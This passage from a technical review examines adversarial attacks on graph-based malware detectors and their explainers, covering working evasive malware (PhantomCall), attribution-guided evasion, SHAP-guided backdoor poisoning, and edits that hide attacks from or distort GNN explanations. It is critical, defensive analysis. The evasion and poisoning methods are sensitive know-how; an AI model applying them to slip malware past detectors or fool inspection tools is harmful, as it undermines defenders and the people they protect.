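The success rate may include harmless programs that the GNN came to call malicious, because Zapzalka and colleagues count any wrong verdict as a success and half of their dataset was harmless. They also edited extracted graphs and did not report rebuilding the programs. The added material could never run, so they suggest that a defender might remove all of it by pruning unreachable nodes before classification, which means the attack may fail the preprocessing constraint. They warn that pruning could also discard useful parts of the graph, since the software that extracts control flow graphs makes mistakes about what is reachable. Adversarial training was a weaker remedy, as the attack still succeeded 83.33% of the time against a retrained GNN.

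### Attacks that produce working programs

The best current evidence comes from *PhantomCall* (2026), a black-box attack on Windows detectors that meets more of the constraints. The attacker can see the detector's maliciousness score, which is a slight advantage because a commercial product might show only a verdict. *PhantomCall* used malware from 2025 and changed the actual files.

Two of the targets, MalGraph and SAFE+GNN, were graph-based. MalGraph combines control flow graphs with the function call graph, while SAFE+GNN uses only the function call graph. The researchers set each detector's alert threshold so that it wrongly flagged either 0.1% or 1% of harmless programs. The 1% setting is usually harder to evade because the detector raises an alert at a lower score. They also ran two earlier attacks, MalGuise and SRL, under the same conditions. MalGuise produces working programs, while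 SRL, which they had to re-implement, changes only the extracted graph. The table gives the share of flagged malware that each attack got past the detector.

| Attack | Working programs? | MalGraph at 0.1% | MalGraph at 1% | SAFE+GNN at 0.1% | SAFE+GNN at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | No | 51.8% | 30.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MalGuise | Yes | 91.1% | 82.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| *PhantomCall*, best version | Yes | 96.8% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 85.0% |

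MalGuise nearly always beat one graph-based detector but almost never beat the other, SAFE+GNN, which doesn't use the control flow graph that MalGuise alters. SAFE+GNN looks very secure in the first two rows of the table, but not in the table as a whole. A low success rate for one attack is therefore poor evidence that a detector is robust, because another attack may change the part of the program that the detector uses.

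*PhantomCall* attributes the weakness of the graph-based detectors to the pooling step. Average pooling, which SAFE+GNN and the photo viewer's detector use, gives every function the same weight, however little it does. The attack still succeeded at least 84.5% of the time on programs that the detector had scored at 0.95 or higher before the edit, so the evasions were not limited to borderline cases.

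To test whether the edited malware still worked, the researchers ran programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and recorded their calls to Windows functions. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they ran each original twice and used the normal variation to decide how close a match had to be. Of the sampled programs that evaded MalGraph, 90% to 93% kept their behaviour, as did 94% to 97% of those that evaded SAFE+GNN. If the samples are representative, multiplying these shares by the evasion rates gives an estimate that 82% to 91% of the flagged programs could be made both evasive and functional. The estimate doesn't cover packed programs, which the researchers excluded beforehand, or programs that made fewer than 20 Windows function calls, which they left out of the behaviour test.

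The attack does less well on plausibility. The researchers wrote a simple rule that looks for traces of the edit, and it caught 99.9% of the edited files while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless programs. A small change to the attack cut the catch rate to 10.5%, but it also lowered the attack's success against SAFE+GNN at the 1% setting from 85.0% to 50.7%. A broader rule caught every edited file from both versions of the attack but also flagged 9.5% of harmless programs, far too many for everyday use.

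Adversarial training gave mixed results. After the researchers briefly retrained each detector with 300 edited and 300 harmless programs, the attack's success rate at the 1% setting fell to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN but only to 82.7% for MalGraph. An attacker who sees only a detector's scores can therefore evade at least some graph-based detectors most of the time, using programs that run. The researchers did not use an explainer or try to hide the edits from one.

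### Do attributions tell an attacker what to change?

To an attacker, an explanation might look like a list of the parts to change. Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, tested this idea in April 2026. Their detector is not a GNN. It uses RoBERTa, a language model with the transformer architecture, and treats the program as text. Software extracts a graph from the file, walks through it and writes down the names of the functions in the order in which it reaches them. The detector then classifies the program from 16 of these function calls. (Wheeler and colleagues call the graphs control flow graphs, but the nodes are functions, so they are closer to function call graphs.)

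The detector was trained separately on collections of 9,579 and about 148,000 programs, with a fifth of each set aside for evaluation. Its accuracy was 95.35% with the small collection and 94.69% with the large one. For each malicious program, the white-box attack used integrated gradients to give every fragment of text an attribution, a number for how far it pushed the verdict towards malicious or harmless. The attack added up the attributions within each function call, altered every call with a positive total and ran the detector again, repeating this for up to five rounds if the verdict was still malicious.

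Wheeler and colleagues ran three trials for each setting and attempted 2,500 malicious samples in each trial. They report one success rate for all the samples and another that excludes those in which the method found no positive call to change.

| Maximum rounds | Small set, all samples | Small set, changeable samples | Large set, all samples | Large set, changeable samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
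| 1 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 61.5% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 93.8% | 65.5% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 99.4% | 69.9% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 99.7% | 67.4% | 88.2% |

The rates for all samples are the better measure of the threat, since an attacker can't ignore the failures. They range from 88% to 91% with the small training set and from 62% to 70% with the large one. The paper's conclusion reports success rates close to 100% and 94%, which match only the more favourable rate. Its pseudocode also draws the samples from the training data, so the success rate could differ for programs the detector wasn't trained on.

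With the large training set and a single round, the method couldn't change about 28% of the programs because they had no function call with a positive attribution, although the detector had classified them as malicious. Wheeler and colleagues think that some fragments of the function names counted strongly towards the malicious verdict but that other fragments of the same names outweighed them in the total. Whatever the cause, an analyst could not have used the attributions to find which calls made these programs look malicious.

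Wheeler and colleagues altered the extracted call sequences but did not build working programs. They argue that someone with the source code could produce a matching program, but acknowledge that changing many functions could break it. The method sets no limit on how many of the 16 calls it may alter. The experiment therefore does not test whether the program's behaviour is preserved, and it does not consider plausibility or preprocessing.

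The study does not compare the attack with random changes, which is the more serious gap for judging whether explanations are faithful. The attack is close to a $\text{Fid}_+$ test and has the same weaknesses. The altered sequences contain names that were not in the detector's training data, and these could change its prediction regardless of which calls they replace.

If altering the same number of random calls worked almost as often, the attributions would have contributed very little. Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether it would. Random additions almost never worked for Xu and colleagues, but when *PhantomCall* chose the details of its edits at random instead of searching for good ones, it still evaded MalGraph 42% to 48% of the time. Without a random-call comparison, the result of Wheeler and colleagues shows that their detector is fragile but gives little evidence of how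 faithful the attributions were.

A white-box attacker also probably gains little from an explainer. Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients, which such an attacker can already use directly. Explanations would be more useful to an attacker who can't see inside the model.

### Explanations as a guide to poisoning

Some earlier studies examined attackers in that position, but with detectors that used lists of features instead of graphs. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied poisoning, which, unlike an evasion attack, interferes with a model's training. Security companies often train on files that the public submits. An attacker can submit harmless files that share a certain pattern of feature values, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with harmlessness. Malware with the same pattern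 then has a good chance of passing. The attacker doesn't need to falsify any labels, because the submitted files are harmless.

Severi and colleagues chose the pattern using SHAP, an explanation method that applies Shapley values to features. In their main test, the training set had 600,000 Windows files with 2,351 features each. Poisoning 1% of it with an eight-feature pattern cut the detection of marked malware from 100% to less than 3%. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a developer running the usual checks would probably have noticed nothing.

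That attacker could set features at will. When Severi and colleagues built a tool to put the patterns into real Windows files, only 17 of the 2,351 features could be changed safely in arbitrary programs. They then combined this restriction with black-box access, using a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs. The poisoned model detected 44.62% of the marked malware, much more than the earlier 3%, but more than half still got through. Withholding explanations from attackers is therefore only a partial protection, because anyone who can query a model often enough can run an explainer on it.

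This is evidence that SHAP values carry usable information about a model. But Severi and colleagues summed the values over a whole dataset, so errors on individual files could cancel out. An analyst has to judge one file at a time, and the explanation for that file may still be wrong.

### Can attributions warn the defender?

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) asked whether attributions could help defenders. An attacker may need to change only a few features to reverse a verdict that rests on a few, so a verdict that rests on many should be harder to overturn. Evenly spread attributions might therefore be a sign of robustness, and calculating them takes far less computation than simulating an attack.

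One of their two measures of evenness starts from $F(k)$, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the $k$ largest values, ignoring signs. For $m$ features,

$$E = \frac{2}{m-1}\left[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(k)\right]$$

If four features have attributions of 4, 0, 0 and 0, every $F(k)$ is 1 and $E$ is 0. If all four attributions are equal, the values of $F(k)$ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and $E$ is 1. Attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give an $E$ of 0.67.

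Melis and colleagues trained five classifiers on DREBIN's features and ran a white-box attack that could add features but not remove them. For each app, they compared how evenly the attributions were spread across features with how well the classifier withstood the attack. Using Gradient*Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, they found correlations between 0.47 and 0.80, depending on the classifier, for apps from 2010 to 2012. For apps from 2014 to 2016, the correlation was weaker for four of the five classifiers, and only 0.18 for one of them. Integrated gradients gave similar results.

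The plain gradient was no use as a warning. In a linear classifier it is the same for every app, so it can't distinguish a fragile verdict from a robust one. In the one non-linear classifier, more even attributions correlated with less robustness on the newer apps. Anyone who used evenness as a warning would need to know which explanation method produced the attributions.

This comparison is more informative about explanations than a success rate alone, because only the explainer changed while the classifiers and attacks stayed the same. Still, the correlation may partly reflect the apps themselves. Gradient*Input gives no attribution to features an app doesn't have, so an app with more features will tend to get a higher evenness score. If such apps also start with higher malicious scores, they would be harder to disguise whether or not the attributions were right.

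## Can an explainer expose the edit that fooled the classifier?

Melis and colleagues used attributions to estimate how easily an attacker could change a classifier's verdict. An explainer might also help after an attack has worked. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) begin *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* by arguing that if an attacker adds edges to a graph and the prediction changes, those edges must have contributed to the new prediction. A faithful explainer should therefore mark them, and a person reading the explanation could find and remove them.

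Someone must also have a reason to run the explainer. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a system flags a card payment as high-risk and a financial expert examines the explanation. But a malicious program scored as harmless triggers no alert, so an analyst would need another reason to suspect it.

### A test on citation networks

Fan and colleagues tested the idea on Citeseer and Cora, two networks whose nodes are research papers and whose edges are citations. The GNN predicts each paper's topic from its words and citations, so it classifies single nodes in one large graph, whereas a malware detector classifies whole graphs. The attacker picks a paper and adds false citations to it until the predicted topic changes.

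The first test used Nettack, an established attack that isn't designed to evade explainers. It fooled the GNN for about 95% of the targets. Fan and colleagues then ran GNNExplainer, which searches for a separate edge mask for each prediction, and checked whether the edges Nettack added were among the 15 with the highest weights.

They scored the result in several ways. Recall is the share of the added edges that appear in the top 15, and precision is the share of the top 15 that the attacker added. Neither depends on the order of the list, so they also used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for edges near the top. If the attacker added $n$ edges, and those in the list have ranks $r_i$, the usual formula is

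$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i 1/\log_2(r_i+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

Suppose the attacker added two edges and the explainer ranks them third and eighth. Over the top 15 edges, recall is 100%, precision is 2/15 (13%), and NDCG is 0.50. NDCG would be 1 if the two edges ranked first and second, and 0.31 if they ranked fourteenth and fifteenth, but recall and precision would be the same in both cases.

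GNNExplainer did best on papers with few links, where its NDCG was around 0.4. Fan and colleagues concluded that the explainer had potential as an inspection tool, then tried to defeat it.

### Fooling the model and the explainer together

The joint attack, GEAttack, adds edges that must change the prediction to a particular wrong topic and stay out of the explanatory subgraph. These goals conflict because GNNExplainer searches for the edges that best support the current prediction. After a successful attack, that prediction is the wrong topic, which the GNN predicts because of the added edges.

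There is still some room to achieve both. The explainer only approximates, and a few of the original edges may also support the wrong topic once the mask has weakened the edges that opposed it. Fan and colleagues measured the trade-off on Cora by varying the weight that the attack gave to hiding. At a weight of 20, the attack still produced the chosen topic every time. At 50 its success rate fell to 95%, and higher weights made the edges no harder to detect. (Attacks that keep the prediction avoid this conflict. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) prefers them for another reason, which is that an edit that changes both outputs may produce an inherently different graph.)

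The main experiment added a third network, ACM, which links papers by the same author. Each dataset had 40 target papers: the ten with the highest classification scores, the ten with the lowest and 20 chosen at random. The attacker had white-box access and could add as many edges as the target already had. Fan and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. The gradient attack in the table uses the GNN's gradients to choose edges and ignores the explainer.

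| Attack | Citeseer: success | Recall | NDCG | ACM: success | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 55.5% | 64% | 0.39 | 63.7% | 34% | 0.37 |
| Gradient attack | 99.6% | 75% | 0.47 | 100% | 38% | 0.38 |
| Nettack | 99.1% | 66% | 0.38 | 98.0% | 44% | 0.47 |
| GEAttack | 100% | 64% | 0.36 | 100% | 38% | 0.24 |

On Citeseer, GEAttack succeeded every time, but GNNExplainer still put 64% of the forged edges in the top 15, compared with 75% for the gradient attack. NDCG fell from 0.47 to 0.36, so the forged edges that did appear tended to be lower in the list. Someone who checked all 15 edges would have found about 1.5 forged ones per target instead of two.

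Precision was between 9% and 16% for every attack on every dataset, so most of the edges an inspector had to check were genuine. This is largely because there were few false edges to find. The average Citeseer paper has three or four links, and the budget allowed no more false links than that, so even a perfect explainer's list would have contained mostly genuine edges.

The result for random edges is harder to reconcile with the hopeful argument. Random edges changed the prediction only about half the time, yet GNNExplainer marked them as often as it marked GEAttack's. This is probably because when a paper has few links, most of them fit in a list of 15, forged or not. High recall is therefore weak evidence that the explainer found the cause of the mistake. So is the NDCG of around 0.4 in the first test, since random edges scored 0.39 on Citeseer. Random edges aren't a perfect baseline,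 because some of them did influence the GNN, but they show how much of the apparent detection might occur even when the explainer hasn't found the cause.

GEAttack's advantage over attacks that ignore the explainer also varies. On Citeseer its NDCG was only about 0.02 below Nettack's, while the standard deviation across runs seems to have been about 0.05. On Cora its recall was 65%, compared with 64% for Nettack. The clearest evidence that GEAttack can hide its edges comes from ACM, where its NDCG was 0.24, compared with 0.47 for Nettack. But its recall there was 38%, the same as the gradient attack's, so the explainer listed the same share of the added edges for both attacks and ranked GEAttack's lower. That would make the added edges much harder to find for an inspector who reads only the first few edges on the list, but hardly any harder for one who reads all 15.

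Fan and colleagues also tried hiding the edit more crudely, by avoiding the nodes in the explanation of the unedited graph. This did not help on Citeseer, where NDCG stayed at 0.47. An explanation made before the edit is apparently a poor predictor of what the explainer will mark afterwards.

PGExplainer, which uses one trained network to explain many predictions, was worse at exposing the added edges even before the attack was adapted to evade it. On Citeseer it found 40% of the gradient attack's edges. When Fan and colleagues adapted GEAttack to PGExplainer, recall fell to 29%, close to the 27% for random edges, and the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time. In both experiments, the attack was designed to evade the same explainer that the inspector used. Running a second explainer might expose more of the edges, but these results don't show whether it would.

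### How far to trust the success rates

Success rates near 100% partly reflect the choice of targets. Fan and colleagues evaluated the attacks on papers that a basic gradient attack had already fooled, which leaves out the hardest ones. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated seven attacks in about 453,000 experiments in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They report that Fan and colleagues' way of choosing 40 targets also includes too few nodes with many links, which are hard to attack because a few false edges make little difference among many genuine ones. Even without a defence, the GNNs misclassified the best-connected nodes only 5% to 28% of the time when the attacks targeted the training graph.

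These figures can't be used directly to correct GEAttack's results. Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes per node and gave the attacker only grey-box access, while Fan and colleagues let the budget grow with the number of links. An attacker who can double a paper's links has a lot of freedom. With a single change and no interference with training, Ngo and colleagues' best attack against a standard GNN on Cora succeeded 32% of the time.

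A later inspection test also tried to repair the attacked graph. *GISExplainer* (2024) introduces an explainer that builds a connected subgraph edge by edge. The paper attacks ten nodes from Cora, Citeseer and a third citation network, PubMed, with Nettack and a second method, RL-S2V. It then treats the explanations of the wrong predictions as the suspect part of the graph and repairs that part. The GNN's accuracy improved when it was run again on the repaired graph.

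This is closer to what a defender needs than a ranking score, but ten targets is a very small sample, and neither attack tried to evade the explainer. The success may also be partly due to the repair method, which relied on local smoothness, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. That could help identify false citations whether or not the explanation was faithful.

### The smallest change that would alter the verdict

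An attacker looks for a small edit that changes a prediction, and someone trying to understand the prediction may do the same. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change its verdict. For the photo viewer, removing the two edges that GNNExplainer marked lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.44, below the alert threshold. Changing any single edge would not be enough, so removing both is a counterfactual explanation.

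Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, separates this from an attack. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the changed one, $f$ the classifier, $d$ a distance between inputs and $y(x')$ the true label of the changed input. The two definitions are then:

$$\text{counterfactual:}\quad \min_{x'} d(x,x') \;\text{ subject to }\; f(x') \neq f(x)$$

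$$\text{adversarial example:}\quad d(x,x') < \epsilon,\quad f(x') \neq f(x),\quad f(x') \neq y(x')$$

A counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different verdict, and that verdict may be correct. An adversarial example only has to be within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original, but the classifier must misclassify it. Without its two marked edges, the photo viewer never calls `encrypt_file` and is harmless, so the detector is right to pass it and the change doesn't help an attacker.

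*Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, since both alter an input as little as possible to change the output. Freiesleben replies that a classifier that was always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, which seems to settle that the definitions differ. The methods used to search for them can still coincide in practice, and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which they do.

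A counterfactual explanation, the smallest set of edge deletions that changes the verdict, might expose an attacker's edit. If an attacker fooled a GNN by adding three edges, deleting those three would restore the original verdict, so the explanation contains at most three edges. But they may not be the edges the attacker added, and the explanation would then point the inspector to genuine ones.

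*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the connection to build better explanations. Most counterfactual explainers for GNNs only delete edges, and often no deletion changes the prediction. In a made-up loan network, the model approves applicants with an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Adding a connection would get her the loan, but deleting one moves her further from approval. On Cora, a deletion-only explainer found a counterfactual for only 54 of the 280 correctly classified papers tested.

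They explain the difference with a simplified model. Suppose a node keeps its predicted class as long as its score is positive:

$$s(v) = b_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{vu}\, r_u$$

Here $b_v$ comes from the node's own features, and each neighbour $u$ contributes $w_{vu} r_u$. If all the neighbours belong to the same class as $v$, every contribution is zero or more. If $b_v$ plus the smallest contribution is still positive, no deletion that leaves at least one neighbour can change the verdict. Adding an edge to a node of another class can lower the score. If each such edge lowers it by at least $\gamma$, then $s(v)/\gamma$ additions, rounded up, are enough to change the verdict. With a score of 3 and a $\gamma$ of 1.2, that is three edges. Real GNNs often rescale the contributions when the number of neighbours changes, so this is only an approximation.

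ATEX-CF therefore considers both deletions and additions proposed by an attack called GOttack, and penalises changes that would make the graph look unnatural. With a budget of five changes on Cora, this explainer altered the prediction for 72% of the target nodes and needed 1.63 changes on average when it succeeded. The attacks GOttack and Nettack each altered 53% and used all five changes. In a separate comparison, ATEX-CF's success rate dropped from 69% to 46% when it drew its candidate additions at random instead of from GOttack, so the attack's proposals helped.

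Zhang and colleagues also propose that the edges added in a successful attack resemble the counterfactual explanation of the unedited graph. To test this, they attacked the 280 correctly classified papers with GOttack, ran GNNExplainer on the edited graphs and compared its explanations with the attack's edges. This is a weak test of their hypothesis, because GNNExplainer's explanation of an edited graph is a poor substitute for a counterfactual explanation of the original. It is a better test of whether an explainer can expose an attacker's edits. Unlike Fan and colleagues' experiment, it also compares added edges that changed the prediction with added edges that didn't.

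The explanations and the added edges had an average similarity of 0.80 for the 225 successful attacks and 0.39 for the 55 failures, measured on learned representations of the two subgraphs. This supports the hopeful argument, since the explanations resembled the edit more when it fooled the classifier. However, direct comparisons of structure showed a much smaller difference, with a common-subgraph score of 0.33 for successes and 0.24 for failures. The failures may also have been concentrated among well-connected papers, where the explainer has many genuine edges to choose from besides the five added ones. GOttack, unlike GEAttack, is also not designed to hide its edges from the explainer.

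## Can an edit change the explanation but not the verdict?

Unlike GEAttack, an explanation attack changes what the explainer marks without changing the verdict. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers several years before they tried them on graphs.

### Images and tables

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, attacked saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image mattered to the classifier. They took 512 correctly classified photographs and made changes too slight for a person to notice. The classifier's labels stayed the same, but the maps changed greatly. In one example, the classifier still recognised a truck while the map highlighted a cloud above it. Random noise changed the maps much less than the deliberate attacks did, but still substantially. At one noise level, the 1,000 most important pixels before and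 after adding noise overlapped by less than 30%.

The map can change without the label because many explainers use the gradient, which measures how much the score $S$ would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a small edit $\delta$ to an image $x$, the score and its gradient change by roughly

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

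Here $H$ is the Hessian matrix, which records how quickly the gradient changes. An edit can barely change the score but greatly change the gradient. Suppose a score is the product of two features with values 2.4 and 2.5. The score is 6, and its gradient is 2.5 for the first feature and 2.4 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Swapping the values leaves the score at 6 but makes the second feature rank higher, although each value moves by only 0.1. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they are non-linear and have so many inputs. In their tests, explanations held up better for the smaller images in the CIFAR-10 dataset than for the large photographs, as this account would predict.

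In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) used white-box access to attack image classifiers and their explainers together. Their edits made two classifiers choose a particular wrong class at least 96% of the time, while the maps from four kinds of explainer stayed close to those for the unedited images. They attribute this to the explainer describing only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can manipulate the explanation and the verdict separately.

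The attacker can also be the model's maker. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race alone. LIME explains a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input and fitting a simple formula to the results. Most of those copies don't resemble real defendants, so the classifier could recognise them and apply a harmless rule instead. LIME then ranked a meaningless feature above race for every defendant in the test set, although the classifier still judged real defendants by race alone.

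Malware authors can rarely supply the detector, so this attack is less relevant to them. But the attack exploits a weakness that GNNExplainer shares, since GNNExplainer also relies on a model's behaviour on inputs that could not exist.

### Two edits to a molecule

Li and colleagues extended the question to graphs in 2024. In one of their examples, a GNN flags a social network user as malicious, and the explainer marks the user's links to other malicious accounts as the reason. If the user adds carefully chosen links to ordinary people, the GNN may still flag the account while the explainer marks the new links instead. A moderator who believes the explanation would then suspect the wrong people.

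Let $E$ be the edges of the original graph $G$, $\tilde{E}$ the edges of the edited graph $\tilde{G}$, and $E_S$ and $\tilde{E}_S$ the edges that the explainer marks in each. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\tilde{E}}\; |E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde{E}, \quad |E \,\triangle\, \tilde{E}| \le \xi, \quad \Lambda(G, \tilde{G}) < \tau, \quad f(\tilde{G}) = y$$

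The attacker tries to push as many edges as possible out of the explanation, but may not delete any of them from the graph. Without this rule the problem would be trivial, because an explainer can't mark an edge that no longer exists. The perturbation budget $\xi$ limits how many edges the attacker can add or remove. $\Lambda$ compares how many connections the nodes have before and after the edit, and the strict threshold $\tau$ is meant to make the edit hard to notice. The GNN $f$ must still give the correct label $y$.

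Li and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who knows the explainer's loss and which edges it marked, but not the edges' weights, the explainer's parameters or how it was trained. These limits apply only to what the attacker knows about the explainer. Because the loss includes the GNN's prediction, the attack also seems to need the GNN's gradients, which someone who can only submit files to a commercial detector would not have.

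The best-known results come from MUTAG, the collection of molecules on which Luo and colleagues tested PGExplainer. The attacker could change two edges in each of 40 molecules, which had 97 edges on average. The table gives the share of the explanation that changed for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, another method that scores edges. The "simple rule" uses the explainer's edge weights to choose edits, and the grey-box attacker doesn't see those weights. The last column is for an attacker who has to guess the explainer's loss.

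| Explainer | Random edits | Simple rule | Grey-box attack | Attack with a guessed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 42.4% | 64.8% | 42.5% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 55.6% | 64.8% | 49.0% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 26.5% | 69.9% | 47.5% |

The grey-box attack changed 65% to 70% of the explanation. The requirement to keep the verdict rarely ruled out an edit, since at most 4.2% of the edits the attack tried on these molecules changed the GNN's label. The attack took only about four seconds per molecule on a laptop.

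### How much would have changed anyway?

Two random edits changed 26% to 45% of the explanation. The attack added about 44 percentage points to that for GSAT, 30 for GNNExplainer and 20 for PGExplainer. For PGExplainer, random edits alone produced more than two-thirds of the change reported under attack.

This is probably partly because an explainer marks a fixed number of edges, however close their weights are. Suppose it marks two edges and the four highest weights are 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. A slight change in the weights can replace the second edge, and half the explanation then counts as changed.

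Chance may also have changed some of the explanations. Li and colleagues list PGExplainer and GSAT as having a random element, so either method might give different explanations in two runs on the same molecule. The repeat-run check from *Measuring What Matters* would show how much of PGExplainer's 45% came from the edits. GNNExplainer had no random element in this experiment, so its 35% is better evidence that the explanations are sensitive to small edits, even those not chosen to do harm.

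The comparison also slightly favours the attack, because the attack could try several combinations of additions and deletions on the explainer and keep the one that changed the explanation most. Li and colleagues do not describe any such selection for the random edits. If an explainer's output varies by chance, picking the largest of several changes will exaggerate the attack's effect.

Still, the attack changes explanations more than random edits do. The difference is clearest in a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, where the explanations had 25 edges and the attacker could change ten. Random edits changed 8% of PGExplainer's explanation, while the attack changed 36%. For GNNExplainer the figures were 21% and 42%, and for GSAT they were 12% and 32%.

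Random edits disturbed PGExplainer more than any other explainer on the molecules and less than any other on the products. Agarwal and colleagues had found it the least unstable of eight explainers, but such rankings evidently depend on the data.

The edits also change how the explainer ranks edges that were already in the graph. In a set of Reddit discussion threads, each explanation had ten edges and the attacker could change two. Two new edges can make up at most 20% of an explanation, but the attack changed 48% of GNNExplainer's explanation and 57% of GSAT's, so most of the change came from reranking existing edges. An analyst could not find the edit simply by looking among the newly marked edges.

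### Attackers who know less

When the attacker had to guess the loss, the attack on MUTAG changed 42% to 49% of the explanation. It clearly beat both baselines there only for GSAT, although Li and colleagues say that this version still does better than both. For GNNExplainer it was level with the simple rule, and for PGExplainer it was worse than the rule and only four points better than random edits. They call this version black-box, but the attacker still sees which edges the explainer marked and seems to need the same access to the GNN.

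Edits designed for one explainer can also change the output of others. Li and colleagues ran four explainers of other types on edited graphs from their main attack. These explainers use gradients, the GNN's internal representations, a simpler substitute model or a trained generator. On MUTAG, the edits changed 35% to 54% of their explanations.

That is much lower than the original 65% to 70%, but random edits also had less effect on these explainers, changing only 11% to 18%. The attack added 19 to 36 points over random edits, not far below the 20 to 44 it added for the explainers it was designed for. If an analyst runs a second explainer as a check, the edit may therefore have disturbed both explanations. Disagreement between the two is a reason for suspicion, though explainers often disagree on unedited inputs too.

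Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for images, where attacks often failed to transfer between different types of explainer. They suggest using several explainers together as a defence. The difference may come more from the attackers' goals than from the type of input. Zhang and colleagues' attack had to reproduce the unedited image's map, while Li and colleagues counted any change as a success. It should be easier to disturb two explainers at once than to make both give the same false answer.

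This also limits what we can infer from the results about whether a malware author could succeed. An author who wants the explainer to mark `draw_window` needs a particular wrong explanation. An edit that moves the explanation from one piece of malicious code to another would score highly in these experiments but help the author little.

### GXAttack and planted explanations

Earlier tests on graphs had mostly used random edits, or edits that also changed the prediction. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, published around the same time as the work by Li and colleagues, introduced GXAttack, a white-box attack that was designed for PGExplainer and leaves the prediction unchanged. The attacker knows everything about the GNN and the explainer and can add or remove up to 15 edges.

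The graphs were artificial, with planted patterns such as houses, and the GNN's task was to classify single nodes. Because the researchers knew which edges belonged to the pattern, they could measure how accurate each explanation was as well as how much it changed. They calculated accuracy with the Jaccard index, counting the top 25% of edges as marked.

They compared GXAttack with two kinds of random edit. One flipped 15 edges at random. The other rewired edges near the target node, making 16 changes in all. These are the average results for one of the seven datasets, a graph of about 300 nodes:

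| | GXAttack | Random flips | Random rewiring nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges changed | 5.6 | 15 | 16 |
| Explanation accuracy before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Explanation accuracy after | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Labels changed | 0.2% | 1.1% | 19.9% |
| Average change in predicted probability | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Cosine similarity of the two explanations | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.941 |

In its best result, on a 300-node graph, GXAttack cut the explanations' accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38 with fewer than six edge flips on average, and changed almost no labels. Across all seven datasets, the accuracy fell by 0.09 to 0.27. More computing time would probably have made the attack more damaging, because tripling the number of search steps on the 300-node graph increased the fall from 0.27 to 0.36. The attack was less effective on predictions the GNN made with over 90% confidence and on nodes with many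 connections.

The labels stayed the same, but the GNN's probability for the original label changed by an average of 0.14 on this graph. A change of that size could lower the photo viewer's score from 0.80 to 0.66, which is still an alert but may put it further down an analyst's queue. An attack that keeps the verdict can still affect how soon anyone reads the explanation.

The random flips are a weak baseline because they were apparently spread over the whole graph. A GNN with two rounds of message passing uses only a node's neighbours and their neighbours, so most of the 15 flips would have been too far away to affect the target, and the predicted probability hardly moved.

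Random rewiring in the right area did far more damage to the explanations than GXAttack. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* dismisses it because it changed a fifth of the labels, but the other four-fifths stayed the same. If the averages cover the same nodes, the average explanation accuracy for nodes that kept their label was at most about 0.06, because the overall average was 0.045.

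Random rewiring usually left the verdict unchanged and still ruined the explanation, but it used nearly three times as many edits and may have destroyed some of the planted patterns. A fairer baseline would make about six random edits near the target and count only the cases where the verdict stayed the same.

### What did the fall in accuracy measure?

Cosine similarity compares the two explanations directly, and a value of 1 means they are the same. For GXAttack it was 0.975. Judged by this measure alone, the attack appears to have done almost nothing, and 15 random flips, which left the accuracy intact, appear to have done more. The researchers say that cosine similarity isn't necessarily related to the loss of accuracy, and they give this as a reason for not using real-world data, where the right explanation is usually unknown.

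The cosine similarity of 0.975 is also hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy from 0.64 to 0.38. If two explanations mark the same number of edges, their cosine similarity is the fraction of marked edges they share. A value of 0.975 would then mean that only one marked edge in 40 had changed, which is far too few to cause that fall. Either the cosine similarity was computed over a much larger part of the graph than the accuracy was, or the accuracy fell partly for reasons other than changes in the marked edges.

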